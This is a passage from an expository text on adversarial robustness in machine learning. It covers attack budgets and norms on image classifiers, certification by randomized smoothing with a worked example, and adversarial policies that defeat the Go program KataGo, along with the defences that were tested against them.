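The match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The human figure of about 90% assumes that people would have labelled all 7,371 remaining images correctly, which nobody checked. The altered images were also designed to fool the network, not people, and three colleagues who work on the subject are not typical viewers.

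A network that makes fewer errors under attack has not necessarily learned to categorize images as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which studies 21 robust ImageNet networks.

### Errors just outside the budget

Adversarial training only rewards the network for being right within the budget. On MNIST, Mądry and others found that accuracy dropped sharply soon after the change per pixel exceeded the 0.3 used in training. This would be explained by their network's tendency to push each pixel towards black or white. If a network treats every grey level below 0.35 as black, changing a black pixel by 0.3 has no effect, but changing it by 0.4 has a large one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy declined more gradually.

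A developer cannot solve this by raising the budget indefinitely. Once each pixel can change by 0.5, the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier could tell them apart.

Robustness under one norm also may not hold under another. The MNIST network at first seemed to withstand l2 changes as large as 4.5, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell noted that this test used PGD and that other l2 attacks later cut the network's accuracy to 35%. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under three norms and concludes that using several norms exposes worst-case failures that testing under a single norm misses. A leaderboard figure of 73.71% therefore describes one shape of neighbourhood around each image, and the network may have many more errors just outside it.

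### Turning an error rate in noise into a guarantee

All the robust accuracies so far are upper bounds, since they depend on attacks that may have missed something. Randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019, gives a lower bound. It replaces the classifier f with a vote. To label an image x, the developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and outputs the most common label. Suppose f gives the winning label to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and no other label to more than p_B. Then the outcome of the vote stays the same for every change with an l2 norm below:

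R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If σ = 0.5 and f labels 99% of the noisy copies "dog", the other labels share the remaining 1%, so p_B is at most 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, which gives R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof covers the worst case, in which the other 1% all lies behind a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the image. If the attacker moves the image one standard deviation (0.5) towards that boundary, f still labels 91% of the noisy copies "dog". The vote is tied only when the image has moved 1.16. No other arrangement makes "dog" lose votes faster.

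Ford and colleagues' formula gives the same number for an error rate of 1%, but there it predicts the distance to f's nearest error. Here it is a distance within which the vote cannot change. Even so, f itself may have an error right beside the image, as with the panda, but a small region of errors contains too few of the noisy copies to change the vote.

If "dog" is correct and no change shorter than R alters the true label, the voting classifier makes no errors within distance R of the input. The same proof also guarantees that an incorrect vote stays incorrect within that distance.

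In practice, the developer has to estimate p_A from a sample. If 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "dog", we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.9865, which lowers R to 1.11. Even if all 10,000 get that label, R is only about 1.6. Guaranteeing a distance of 2.5 at this noise level would take about 24 million copies of a single image, all with the same label. This supports Sutton and colleagues' complaint that noise is an inefficient way to certify robustness.

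The guarantee is also much weaker in the l-infinity norm. An R of 1.16 covers every change of up to 5 grey levels per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, but only changes of less than one grey level in a typical ImageNet input. f also has to classify very noisy pictures, since noise with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 has a typical length of 28, about 24 times this R.

### Errors on a Go board

Go is a useful comparison because the attacker finds errors without making small changes to an input. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The error set corresponds to the positions where a program makes a losing blunder, and the attacker may use any legal moves to reach them.

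In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and others attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The attackers trained a second program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own turns. This program could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but had no access to the weights or gradients.

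The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger in time. The attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, far above the 64 or so it needs to be superhuman, and it could still win when KataGo examined ten million. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

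Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Studying the losing positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions like those in the attack.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the attacker, trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times.
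- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the old architecture was to blame.

The first defended program never lost to the original attack, and the second lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained on. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each program. The win rates depend heavily on how far the defender searches, so the table lists the amount of search with each win rate.

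| Defence | New attack | Continuations examined per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Losing positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Losing positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
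| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, the program needlessly gives up two stones and plays as if it could take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group that had seemed dead turns out to be alive. In February 2024 the developer added examples of this attack and of the newer ring attack to the training, but by May another ring attack was winning more than half its games.

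The attacks took fairly little computing. The gift attack used 6% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5% of what had gone into the nine-round program. But that second attacker almost stopped winning once the defender searched eight times as far, so the nine rounds had helped somewhat.

The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the shape of the group inside. These differences are slight to a person, and Tseng and colleagues report that even novices can easily learn the defence. The programs learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. The transformer's losses suggest that this problem isn't limited to one architecture. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program whose only opponent has the same weaknesses is never forced to find them.

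### Whether the error set shrinks or moves

Adversarial training moved the error set of Mądry and others' first CIFAR-10 network away from many of the images it classified correctly, but also made the network misclassify more clean photographs. Its error rate on clean photographs rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, so by that measure μ(E) more than doubled. The share of images that PGD could turn into errors within 8 grey levels fell to 54%, whereas AutoAttack succeeds on every image with an ordinary network. The network that Ford and colleagues tested, which became worse in fog after PGD training, fits the same pattern.

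Between 2018 and 2024, error rates fell both on clean inputs and under attack. The best network on the leaderboard has a clean error rate of 6.3%, compared with 12.9% for Mądry and others' network, and an error rate under attack of 26%, compared with 56%. The improvement under the l-infinity norm is real, and it came from more data, larger networks and better training. It fits the view that many adversarial examples are ordinary errors that a better classifier would not make. The lost clean accuracy also fits the feature account, as it did with the medical images.

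The Go programs improved less, probably because their defenders could not search the whole neighbourhood of each position. With images, PGD searches for the worst change within a fixed budget at every step of training. In Go, each attacker supplies one strategy, and the program learns to beat it and close variants. Finding new strategies was the bottleneck, and over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program.
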